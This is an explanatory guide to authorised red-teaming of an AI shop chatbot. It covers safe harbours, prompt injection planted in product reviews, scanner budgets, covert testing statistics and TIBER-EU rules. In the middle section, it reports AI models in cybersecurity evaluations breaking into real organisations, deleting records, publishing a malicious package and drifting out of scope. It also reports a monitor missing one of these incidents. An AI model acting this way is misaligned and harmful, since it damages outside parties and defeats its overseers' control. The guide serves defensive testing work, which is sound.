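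Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers faults in its websites and systems, but not adversarial testing of its models. The company runs a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. Accepted participants get a free model alias, a separate name they use to reach a model set up for the programme. This seems good for both sides, since the participants' requests arrive where Anthropic expects them.

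Verified-access programmes let security professionals use a model to attack or defend other systems with fewer refusals. The Red Team tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* covers authorised penetration testing, but the usage policy still applies in full, so approval isn't permission to jailbreak Claude. Members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme must also follow OpenAI's usage policies.

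A firm that tests other companies' systems needs Anthropic's approval for work on its own systems and a separate approval for each service it offers clients. Under the approval for managed services, the firm's staff operate the model and review the results, and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but warned in October that high demand was causing delays. A tester who needs the programme should probably apply before agreeing on a start date.

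These programmes also have substantial requirements. Anthropic requires data retention for most members to monitor for misuse. Applicants for the Red Team tier must attest to background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic, among other safeguards. Verification therefore suits established firms better than a student who wants to report a fault in a chatbot.

### A safe harbour for everyone else

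That student risks a lawsuit or the loss of an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue them and would treat their work as authorised under the main American anti-hacking law. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and would restore any it had wrongly restricted.

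In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to systems within the agreed scope, report faults promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. Anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete every copy.

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven developers they compared. Much of their other evidence comes from informal discussions with colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who avoided such research because of the legal risk. The sample can't show how common suspensions were.

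One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what a person did, as judged afterwards, so anyone who stole data or broke the disclosure rules would have none. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come long after the event, but less so for account bans, because an automated system may ban an account within hours over requests that look the same whoever sent them.

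Longpre and colleagues suggest two remedies for account suspensions. A university or other trusted body could vet researchers in advance and answer for any misuse of the keys it issued, or an open appeals process could restore accounts afterwards. Advance vetting prevents more false alarms because the key identifies the research. However, companies could choose friendly partners, a risk the paper recognises, so researchers without the right connections would still need the appeals process.

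The legal half of the proposal has made more progress. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic work on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that it was meant to build on earlier protections for security research, including a US Justice Department policy change. Under that 2022 policy, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

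HackerOne lets each organisation decide whether to adopt the text, and adopting it doesn't change which systems are in scope. An organisation that adopts it shouldn't decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith, and can't withdraw protection afterwards. This addresses one of the main complaints of Longpre and colleagues, that companies keep the decision about good faith to themselves. Anthropic's disclosure policy still reserves that decision for Anthropic's "sole determination".

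Technical protection, such as protection from account suspension, has advanced much less than legal protection. A company that adopts HackerOne's text promises not to take legal action, but it could still suspend the researcher's account. Microsoft offers a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing but reserves the right to respond to anything that looks malicious, whatever the intent. A safe harbour also binds only the organisation that grants it, so if the shop adopts HackerOne's text, its model provider is not bound by that promise.

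### Ways to leave less behind

Testers read the documentation first because this puts no load on the service. The shop can hand over its system prompt, list of tools and logging settings, so the tester doesn't have to ask dozens of questions. But documents describe what somebody meant to build, and an old tool may still be connected months after it has disappeared from the list, so it is worth sending a few requests to check the documents.

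Testing on a staging copy keeps mistakes away from customers. If the shop rents its model, requests from the copy still reach the provider, so the tester needs the provider's consent. Small differences between the copy and the live service, such as an older system prompt or a dummy tool that accepts every command, may also hide faults. The tester should list these differences and try a few important cases on the live service.

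Scanners often contain dozens of prompts that vary a single trick. Removing near-duplicates reduces the number of requests proportionally, but may drop the one wording that would have worked. Keeping two or three quite different versions of each trick reduces that risk and adds few requests.

Testers can reduce the footprint further by choosing cases for what the answers would reveal. If the chatbot has no tool for reading files, testers will learn the same thing from each of 300 prompts that ask it to read files. And if the shop would fix two faults with the same change, finding the second adds little. This method depends on the tester's understanding of the system, so it tends to miss faults that nobody imagined. Running a small random sample of the discarded cases may find some of them.

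A marker action is a harmless act that proves a harmful one was possible. For example, a tester could check whether text in a product review can control a shop's agent by planting an instruction in a review to write "test 4817" in the notes of an invented order. If the note appears, the agent followed the instruction, and no customer's order was affected. The marker doesn't show how much damage a real attacker could do, and a safety classifier that allows the note might still have blocked a refund. Both Microsoft and Anthropic tell testers to go no further than a basic proof, so a marker is often the most they are allowed to do.

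The same test should use invented data, so that a successful attack exposes no real person's data. Real records are messier, with apostrophes in surnames and orders that were partly cancelled years ago. Some faults appear only with records like these, so the tester can add similar irregularities to the invented records.

A rate cap lowers the load at any moment but not the total, and it can hide faults that appear only when the service is busy. A spending cap stops an unattended program stuck in a loop, but it may also end the test early. If the tester runs the cases in random order, those completed before the cap will still be a fair sample of the whole.

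Labelling a test saves staff from investigating it as an intrusion. Microsoft asks bounty testers to include "MSOBB" in their account or tenant name where possible. The shop could issue a key used only for the test. The label belongs in the account name or connection details, because a model may behave differently if its prompt contains "this is a test". Staff who see a label may also relax, so a labelled test is weak evidence of how they would handle a real intruder. Because anyone can copy a label, staff should check it against a list of current tests.

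The agreement should name someone who can stop the test at any hour and reach the tester within minutes. This contact is worth having because Microsoft may interrupt even valid activity. If it interrupts a test on Azure, the tester is supposed to reply with the customer's authorisation and a description of the work, and having both ready shortens the delay considerably. The contact does not help find faults, however, and a nervous one may stop a useful test too soon.

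Cleaning up means removing test accounts, keys, planted reviews and invented orders, as well as anything an agent saved for later, since an instruction left in its memory could take effect weeks after the test. The tester needs to write down each change as it happens, because nobody will remember all of them. The tester won't be able to remove traces from backups or the provider's own records. The shop's logs should be kept, because they show what the tester did and can be used to check whether the faults are fixed.

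### A request budget for a scanner

Garak, a free scanner maintained by the chip company Nvidia, sorts its prompts into groups, each built around one kind of weakness. (Garak's own term for a group is "probe", which elsewhere means a single request.) In its 2025 releases, the default settings were five answers to each prompt and a soft limit of 256 prompts for groups that can grow. Defaults change, so a tester should read them in the installed version. The number of requests to the service is roughly

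$$R=g\sum_i p_i\,t_i$$

where $g$ is the number of answers per prompt, $p_i$ the number of prompts in group $i$, and $t_i$ the number of turns in each conversation.

Suppose the shop's tester starts with 40 single-turn groups of 256 prompts. That makes 40 × 256 × 5 = 51,200 requests. The budget below assumes 1,205 input tokens and 200 output tokens per request, at invented prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens.

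| Plan | Total requests | On the live service | Cost | Time at one a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 groups | 51,200 | 51,200 | $339 | 14.2 hours |
| Only the 15 groups that suit the chatbot | 19,200 | 19,200 | $127 | 5.3 hours |
| A quarter of prompts removed as near-duplicates | 14,400 | 14,400 | $95 | 4 hours |
| One answer each, then four more for 5% of prompts | 3,456 | 3,456 | $23 | 58 minutes |
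| The same on a staging copy, then 40 prompts five times each on the live service | 3,656 | 200 | $24 | 61 minutes |

Testers cut total requests by the largest proportion when they ask each question once and repeat only those whose first answer looks interesting. This is also the riskiest cut, because a fault that shows up in one answer in five has a 20% chance of appearing on the first try and a 67% chance of appearing at least once in five tries. The last plan sends slightly more requests than the one before it, but only 200 of them go to the service that customers use.

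Side effects are a better reason than money to shrink this test, since even the full scan costs less than a day of a tester's time. If every question led the chatbot to look up an order, as the parcel question did, 51,200 questions would cause 102,400 model calls and 51,200 database queries. A tester should therefore send ten requests first, count everything they trigger, and multiply to estimate the effects of the full scan. Some services can also return several answers to a single request, so there could be fewer requests than answers.

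PyRIT, Microsoft's free testing toolkit, can test a service through conversations, using one model to write each message and another to judge the reply. A test with 50 goals and ten turns per goal sends 500 requests to the service and up to 500 to each of the two helper models, so up to two thirds of the requests go to models that aren't being tested. The helper models' providers also receive the attack text, and the tester needs to follow their rules too.

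Each turn also resends the conversation so far. If the fixed instructions take 1,200 tokens, each question 50 and each answer 200, a ten-turn conversation uses 23,750 input tokens, compared with 12,500 for ten separate questions. Both make ten requests, so the spending cap should count tokens, not only requests.

### Seven runs that reached the outside world

No request budget would have prevented the most serious public failures of authorised AI testing in 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. The prompts said there was no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and did have access.

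The four incidents involved seven runs. Six of them were among the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, a rate of about one in 23,500, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Model | What happened outside the test |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records |
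| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped on concluding that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

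The scan of 9,000 targets was the largest of these incidents by volume. In July Anthropic judged the first incident in the table, the attack on the company with the shared name, to be the most serious, but by September it was most worried about the behaviour behind the malicious package. That package was online for about an hour, and after the upload the remaining activity came from other people's machines. A network rule that blocked outgoing connections would have stopped the upload, whereas a cap of one request per second would only have delayed it. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

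These tests also had a large footprint, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July had not noticed the intrusions. Whether a test goes undetected is therefore a poor measure of how well testers have limited its footprint.

The number of runs still affects the risk of an escape. Cybersecurity tests reward persistence, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, so even a rare escape will probably happen eventually if the environment has a hole. Fewer runs would lower that risk, and a sealed environment makes each run far safer.

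Written limits are a weaker form of containment. None of the prompts had stated which systems were in scope, so Anthropic later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder added. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder, and in none when there was no reminder. A tester should state the scope clearly, but shouldn't rely on a sentence at the start of a task to keep the model in scope for the 10 to 34 hours that these runs lasted.

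Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. In September it said it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. It now thinks the models read the evidence in a biased way and were reckless. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but during the run the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. This is Anthropic's account of its own models, though it has released the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR.

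Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no connection except to the model itself, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. The tester should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than tell the model there is no internet, which may be false. A monitor given the test's scope should end any run that goes outside it.

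The shop's tester can apply most of this in an afternoon. The staging copy needs dummy versions of the courier and email tools, and a firewall that lets it reach only the model provider. Before an automated scan, the tester can try to fetch an outside page from the copy and confirm that the attempt fails. The tester can also check what the scanner does when the staging copy is down, in case somebody has set the live service as a fallback.

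Isolation has limits too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Some tests also need internet access, including one by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on live systems. Testers then have to rely more on monitoring, which should cover network connections as well as the model's explanations. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

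## Stealth against thoroughness

The shop's tester has so far worked with the staff's knowledge. The owner may also want to find out whether anyone would notice a real attack, which calls for a covert test, one that is authorised but that the defending staff don't know about. A tester who has to go unnoticed can't send thousands of requests in an hour. Sending fewer makes an alert less likely, but it also makes the tester less likely to find anything.

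### Coverage and the chance of a flag

Suppose the chatbot has a fault that shows up with probability $p$ on each attempt, and a detector flags each attempt with probability $q$. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance that all $n$ attempts miss the fault is $(1-p)^n$. Coverage is the probability that the test finds the fault if it is there:

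$$C(n)=1-(1-p)^n$$

By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one flag is

$$F(n)=1-(1-q)^n$$

The table uses a fault that shows up in 1% of attempts and a detector that flags 0.5% of them.

| Attempts | Coverage | Chance of at least one flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 299 | 95% | 78% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

A tester needs 299 attempts to reach 95% coverage, and by then an alert is likely. Stopping at 50 attempts lowers the chance of an alert to 22%, but the test will probably miss the fault.

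Combining the two formulas removes $n$:

$$F=1-(1-C)^{r},\qquad r=\frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{q}{p}$$

For a given coverage, the chance of a flag therefore depends almost entirely on the ratio of $q$ to $p$. If the fault and the flags were both ten times rarer, the tester would need 2,995 attempts for 95% coverage, and the chance of a flag would still be 78%.

| Ratio q/p | Chance of a flag at 50% coverage | Chance of a flag at 95% coverage |
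| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 7% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 78% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 75% | 99.8% |

Sending fewer requests only moves the tester along one row of this table. To reach a better row, the tester needs attempts that are more likely to reveal the fault. If the shop gives the tester its system prompt and list of tools, and this raises $p$ from 1% to 5%, 59 attempts are enough for 95% coverage and the chance of a flag falls to 26%. An owner who wants a quiet test to find faults should therefore give the tester detailed information beforehand.

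These figures assume that the tester can carry on after a flag. If the first flag ends the test, 299 planned attempts give only 66% coverage, and planning more attempts barely raises it. Each attempt is twice as likely to reveal the fault as to raise a flag, so the tester finds the fault before raising a flag about two times in three. In general, the limit on coverage is roughly $p/(p+q)$.

### When attempts affect one another

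Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a tester has ten kinds of trick, one of which triggers the fault in 10% of attempts while the other nine never do. If the tester spreads 299 attempts evenly across them, coverage is about 96%. If the tester instead picks one kind at random and sends 299 variations of it, the average chance per attempt is still 1%, but coverage falls to 10% because nine of the ten kinds never work.

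The first flag also makes later ones much more likely, because staff who investigate one alert usually look at everything else from the same key.

For detectors that judge a whole window of queries, signal strength is roughly the hostile share squared times the window size. If $h$ of the $N$ queries in a window are test requests, the signal is therefore about $h^2/N$, and doubling $h$ in the same window quadruples it.

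If test requests stand out about as much as the attack queries in Liu and colleagues' tests of MMD, 299 of them in a window of 1,500 would almost certainly raise an alarm, while eight would be indistinguishable from normal variation. The independent model gives the chance of an alarm as 78% for 299 requests and 4% for eight, so it understates the risk of a large test and overstates that of a very small one.

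The pace of the test also matters when windows cover the whole service. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) notes that covert testers have to slow down their scans to avoid notice, which makes such tests slow and expensive. Slowing down helps much less if the defender judges each account separately, because the tester's requests then fill the window however slowly they arrive.

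### What a clean result proves

If $n$ independent attempts find nothing, the highest fault rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After 50 clean attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fault rate is 5.8%. After 299 it is 1.0%, so the tester can report that a fault rate much above 1% is unlikely, but not that there is no fault. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean attempts.

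The 95% means that if the fault rate were 1%, a clean run of 299 would happen only about one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 5% chance that the fault exists, because that also depends on how likely the fault seemed beforehand. If the owner thought there was an even chance of a fault with a 1% rate, 50 clean attempts should lower that to 38%, and 299 to about 5%.

The rate also applies only to the kind of attempts the tester made. If the tester asked the chatbot for other customers' orders in English all 299 times, the result provides little evidence about how it handles requests in Polish or instructions hidden in product reviews.

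The absence of alerts needs the same caution. Fifty attempts without a flag are consistent with a detector that flags up to 5.8% of attempts, so the tester can't conclude that nobody is watching. In the example with a 1% fault and a 0.5% flag rate, a test of 50 attempts has a 47% chance of finding no fault and raising no alert. The owner might conclude that the chatbot has no fault or that the monitoring doesn't work, although the fault was there and the detector was working as designed.

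### Overt, covert and joint tests

In an overt test, the defenders know about the test while it runs. In a joint exercise, testers and defenders also share notes as they work. Security staff call this purple teaming, because it mixes the attacking "red team" with the defending "blue team".

| Design | What the owner can learn | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overt | Which faults the service has | Staff may be more alert than usual |
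| Covert | Whether staff notice an attack and respond well | Few attempts, so it misses many faults |
| Joint | Why an alert failed to fire and what would fix it | No surprise, so it can't measure everyday vigilance |

Scarfone and colleagues wrote the standard American reference on these designs, Special Publication 800-115 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They wrote it for ordinary computer networks, but the distinction between overt and covert tests applies equally well to AI services.

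Scarfone and colleagues consider overt tests cheaper, less risky and more common. The IT staff know about an overt test, so they can help the testers avoid damage and learn by watching. In a covert test, upper management gives full permission but the IT staff aren't told. The testers want to find out how much harm an intruder could do, not to list vulnerabilities, so they normally get in through one of the most basic weaknesses and stop at an agreed point. Covert tests give a better picture of everyday security because administrators aren't on heightened alert.

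In a simple joint exercise at the shop, the tester could ask the chatbot to list its tools while an engineer watches the logs. If no alert appears, they can find out within minutes whether the gateway failed to record the request or the rule failed to match it. After a covert test, finding this out could take them days.

### Rules for keeping a test secret

The most detailed public rules for covert tests come from European finance. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated attacks on the live systems of banks, insurers and similar firms. National authorities choose whether to adopt it, but firms can use it to meet their testing duties under DORA, an EU law on digital resilience.

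Inside the firm, only a small control team knows about the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) calls for a team that is "as small as possible" but includes people who understand the systems and can make critical decisions. It usually includes a senior executive, so that the team can escalate a problem without telling anyone else. Members may have to sign a confidentiality agreement, partly for their own protection, since they have to do their normal jobs without raising suspicion.

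Written authority is even more important when staff don't know about the test, because nobody on duty can vouch for the tester. Scarfone and colleagues recommend a plan that lists permitted and forbidden systems, and say the owner of any outside network usually has to consent in writing too. For a covert test, the plan should also set out what happens when staff detect the activity and report it. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the contract with the testers lists forbidden acts, including uncontrolled changes to data and bribing or threatening employees.

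The control team can halt the test at any time if it is worried about damage. A test manager from the supervising authority follows the test and can refuse to recognise it if someone compromises its quality, safety or secrecy. The testers have to meet the control team and the test manager at least once a week, so both know what the testers are doing even though the defending staff don't.

The attack phase alone lasts at least 12 weeks, and the ECB's estimates for all phases of the test total 60 to 63 weeks. The control team's leader can expect to spend about 410 to 950 hours on it. The ECB treats one test every three years as normal.

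An online shop can't justify that, but it can keep the main safeguards. The owner and one technical manager could act as the control team, with a signed page that states what the tester may do and when. Either should be able to stop the test with a phone call.

### Telling the tester from an intruder

Deconfliction means checking whether observed activity comes from an authorised test or a real intruder. Staff can ask the tester during an overt test, but during a covert one somebody else has to check without revealing that a test is under way.

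Scarfone and colleagues describe a trusted third party who makes sure staff don't launch a full response to an attack before someone has verified that it isn't the test. The ECB gives this job to the control team and recommends having one of its members at the top of the incident-reporting chain, so that serious alerts reach someone who knows about the test.

At the shop, the tester might record the exact time, key and text of every request, in a record the technical manager can read. If an alert fires at 03:10 and the engineer on call reports it to the manager as a possible break-in, the manager compares it with the tester's record. If everything matches, the manager lets the engineer carry on without revealing that it is a test, because the owner wants to see how the engineer responds.

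The manager has to step in before the response does harm. The ECB says intervention is needed when, for example, defenders shut down critical servers or someone files a police report. The control team should then pause the test and reveal as little as it can. If police or other authorities are already involved, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) calls for an immediate halt and at least partial disclosure.

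If the alert doesn't match the record, the shop may have a real intruder. The manager should normally stop the test and tell the staff about it, so they don't waste time on the tester's traffic. The ECB also accepts that a real attack may be a reason to reveal a test. The worst mistake would be to assume that every alert during the test period comes from the tester. If an alert shows the tester's key but the request isn't in the record, it should count as a mismatch, since somebody may have stolen the key.

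Covert tests can also turn into joint ones. When defenders have repeatedly caught the testers near the end of a test, the ECB allows "catch-and-release". The control team tells the defenders about the test and opens a channel between the two sides. The defenders report each sign of intrusion they find, and the testers confirm or deny that it is theirs. If it is, the defenders can unblock the account or machine so that the test continues. The owner still learns whether the defenders can detect the later steps, although the defenders now know about the test. The ECB treats this as a last resort during the attack phase, but it requires a joint exercise within ten weeks of that phase ending.

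### Does a realistic test have to be covert?

The ECB warns that if the defenders know about a test, the firm won't learn how well it can detect and respond to an unexpected attack. People sometimes stretch this into a claim that only covert tests are realistic. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The owner wants to know how the service would cope with a real attack.
2. This depends partly on whether the staff notice the attack and respond well.
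3. Real attackers give no warning.
4. Staff who have been warned behave differently from staff who haven't.
5. Therefore, only a covert test can show how the service would cope.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is plausible, and both the ECB and Scarfone and colleagues rely on it, but neither gives measurements. The direction of the difference is also uncertain, because staff who know about a test may watch more closely or may dismiss real alerts as part of it.

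The conclusion is broader than the premises support. They show that a test of the staff's response has to be covert, but the service's ability to cope also depends on the model and the application. If the chatbot shows one customer another's order in 1% of attempts, it will do so whether or not the staff know about the test. Stealth therefore makes the test of the staff more realistic but doesn't improve the measurement of the model.

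Covert tests are also unrealistic in some ways, because testers have a deadline and a contract, while a real attacker may prepare for months and ignore the law. The ECB compensates by letting the control team give testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, when they get stuck. This is a sensible way to learn more from a limited test, but it makes even the strictest covert framework somewhat less realistic.

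Low volume is a more serious problem. A test of 50 attempts has a 61% chance of missing a fault that appears in 1% of attempts. A single attacker who wants to stay hidden may face the same limit and miss the same faults, but if ten attackers make 50 attempts each, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them finds the fault. Attackers can also carry on under a new account after a ban, while a ban may end the tester's work.

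The model's provider may also mistake the tester for an intruder and suspend the live chatbot. OpenAI took eleven days to restore @log4j's account, and losing a chatbot for that long would be a serious loss for a shop that was testing whether its night shift reads alerts.

For this reason, the shop should keep the test secret only from its own staff. The ECB allows a few people from outside suppliers to join the control team under the same duty of confidentiality. A small customer is unlikely to get a named contact at a large AI company, but it can still get any authorisation that the provider's rules require before starting, without telling its own engineers.

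### Splitting the work

The owner can avoid most of these problems by running a large overt test on the staging copy to look for faults, and a separate short covert test on the live service to see whether the staff respond.

The overt test can also measure the detection software. The tester compares the list of attempts with the list of alerts to find what share the software flagged. This doesn't require secrecy, because announcing a test doesn't change what the software flags. Only the human part of the defence needs a covert test, to measure whether staff notice an alert, understand it and respond sensibly.

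A covert test of that kind needs very few attempts. The tester picks actions that reliably raised an alert in the overt test and repeats them on the live service with invented orders. The staff may believe they act on nine out of ten such alerts. If the staff are right, they have a one in a thousand chance of missing three independent alerts in a row, so three misses would be strong evidence against that belief. Three successes would be weaker evidence for it, because staff who act on only half of their alerts would still get three out of three about one time in eight.

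The order of the tests matters because staff who read alerts and also watch the overt test will recognise the same actions a week later, making the covert result look too good. TIBER-EU avoids this by putting the covert phase before the joint exercise. The shop can get much the same benefit by running the overt test with its developers and leaving out the on-call staff. If the same three people do both jobs, as in many small companies, the shop's best option is probably to leave a month or two between the tests.

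Splitting the work leaves open whether an attacker could find the fault and exploit it before anyone noticed. Multiplying the results of the two tests gives only a crude estimate, because an attacker still looking for a fault may set off more alerts than a tester who already knows where it is. A large bank may need a full covert test to find out. For the shop, knowing the faults and whether anyone reads the alerts is more useful than a single realistic run that might show neither.

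### When a provider quietly changes the answers

The coverage formula assumes that the tester sees the service's real answers. Scarfone and colleagues describe how this can fail on ordinary networks, where a firewall or other security control may block some of the test traffic and hide vulnerabilities. When the traffic crosses an outside network, the testers and the owner may both be unaware of the control.

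An AI provider can return a fluent answer that is worse than its normal one. This is much harder to notice than a blocked request, which produces an error or no answer. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied answers are worth less. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, reports that the users are not supposed to find out, because they could then adjust their technique.

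The agencies are targeting companies that copy models, but a security test can look like copying. The tester sends many varied questions from a new account, at a steady pace set by a program. A provider that wrongly flags the tester could spoil the results without either side realising it.

Suppose the tester sends 299 requests, and after the 60th the provider starts returning altered answers in which the fault can't appear. The tester finds nothing and reports that a fault rate above 1% is unlikely. But only the first 60 requests could have found the fault. The chance of detecting a fault with a 1% rate was therefore 45%, not 95%, and a fault rate of almost 5% is still plausible.

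The opposite error is also possible. If a weaker model writes the altered answers, tricks that fail against the normal model may work on it, and the shop will spend money fixing a fault its customers would never have encountered.

The best-documented case is the hidden downgrading that Anthropic abandoned after criticism in June 2026. The company had disclosed it in Claude Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety and abilities. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which says the downgrading applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as how to build the systems that train them. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

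That average would do little to reassure a tester. Someone who sent 299 requests typical of all traffic would have about a 9% chance of getting at least one weakened answer. But if they were testing a tool that helps engineers train language models, almost all of the answers they got might have been weakened.

Anthropic said it hid the change because "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Hidden safeguards could be narrower and quicker to release, with very few false positives. This helps against probers, but a visible safeguard lets honest testers see which results to discard. Under the revised policy, flagged requests visibly fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

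A visible fallback makes the correction simple. If 60 of the tester's 299 requests fell back to another model, 239 remain and coverage is 91%. The tester can report that figure or ask the provider how to repeat those 60 properly. For either option, the tester has to save the name of the model that answered each request and any reason given for a refusal.

Hidden changes are much harder to catch from outside. The tester could ask the same set of questions at the start and end, then compare the scores. But answers vary even when nothing has changed, and it would take about 80 questions in each round to have a good chance of noticing a fall from 80% correct to 60%. The agencies also accuse the Chinese firms of using similar quality checks to detect countermeasures, so an honest tester who ran them without telling the provider could look even more like a distiller.

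Before the test begins, the tester should ask the provider in writing whether it ever alters answers without notice, and whether it can turn this off, or at least record it, for the key used in the test. If the provider won't say, the report to the shop should state that the coverage figure assumes unaltered answers. This is much less of a problem with a self-hosted model, because the owner controls the model server and can check which model wrote each answer.
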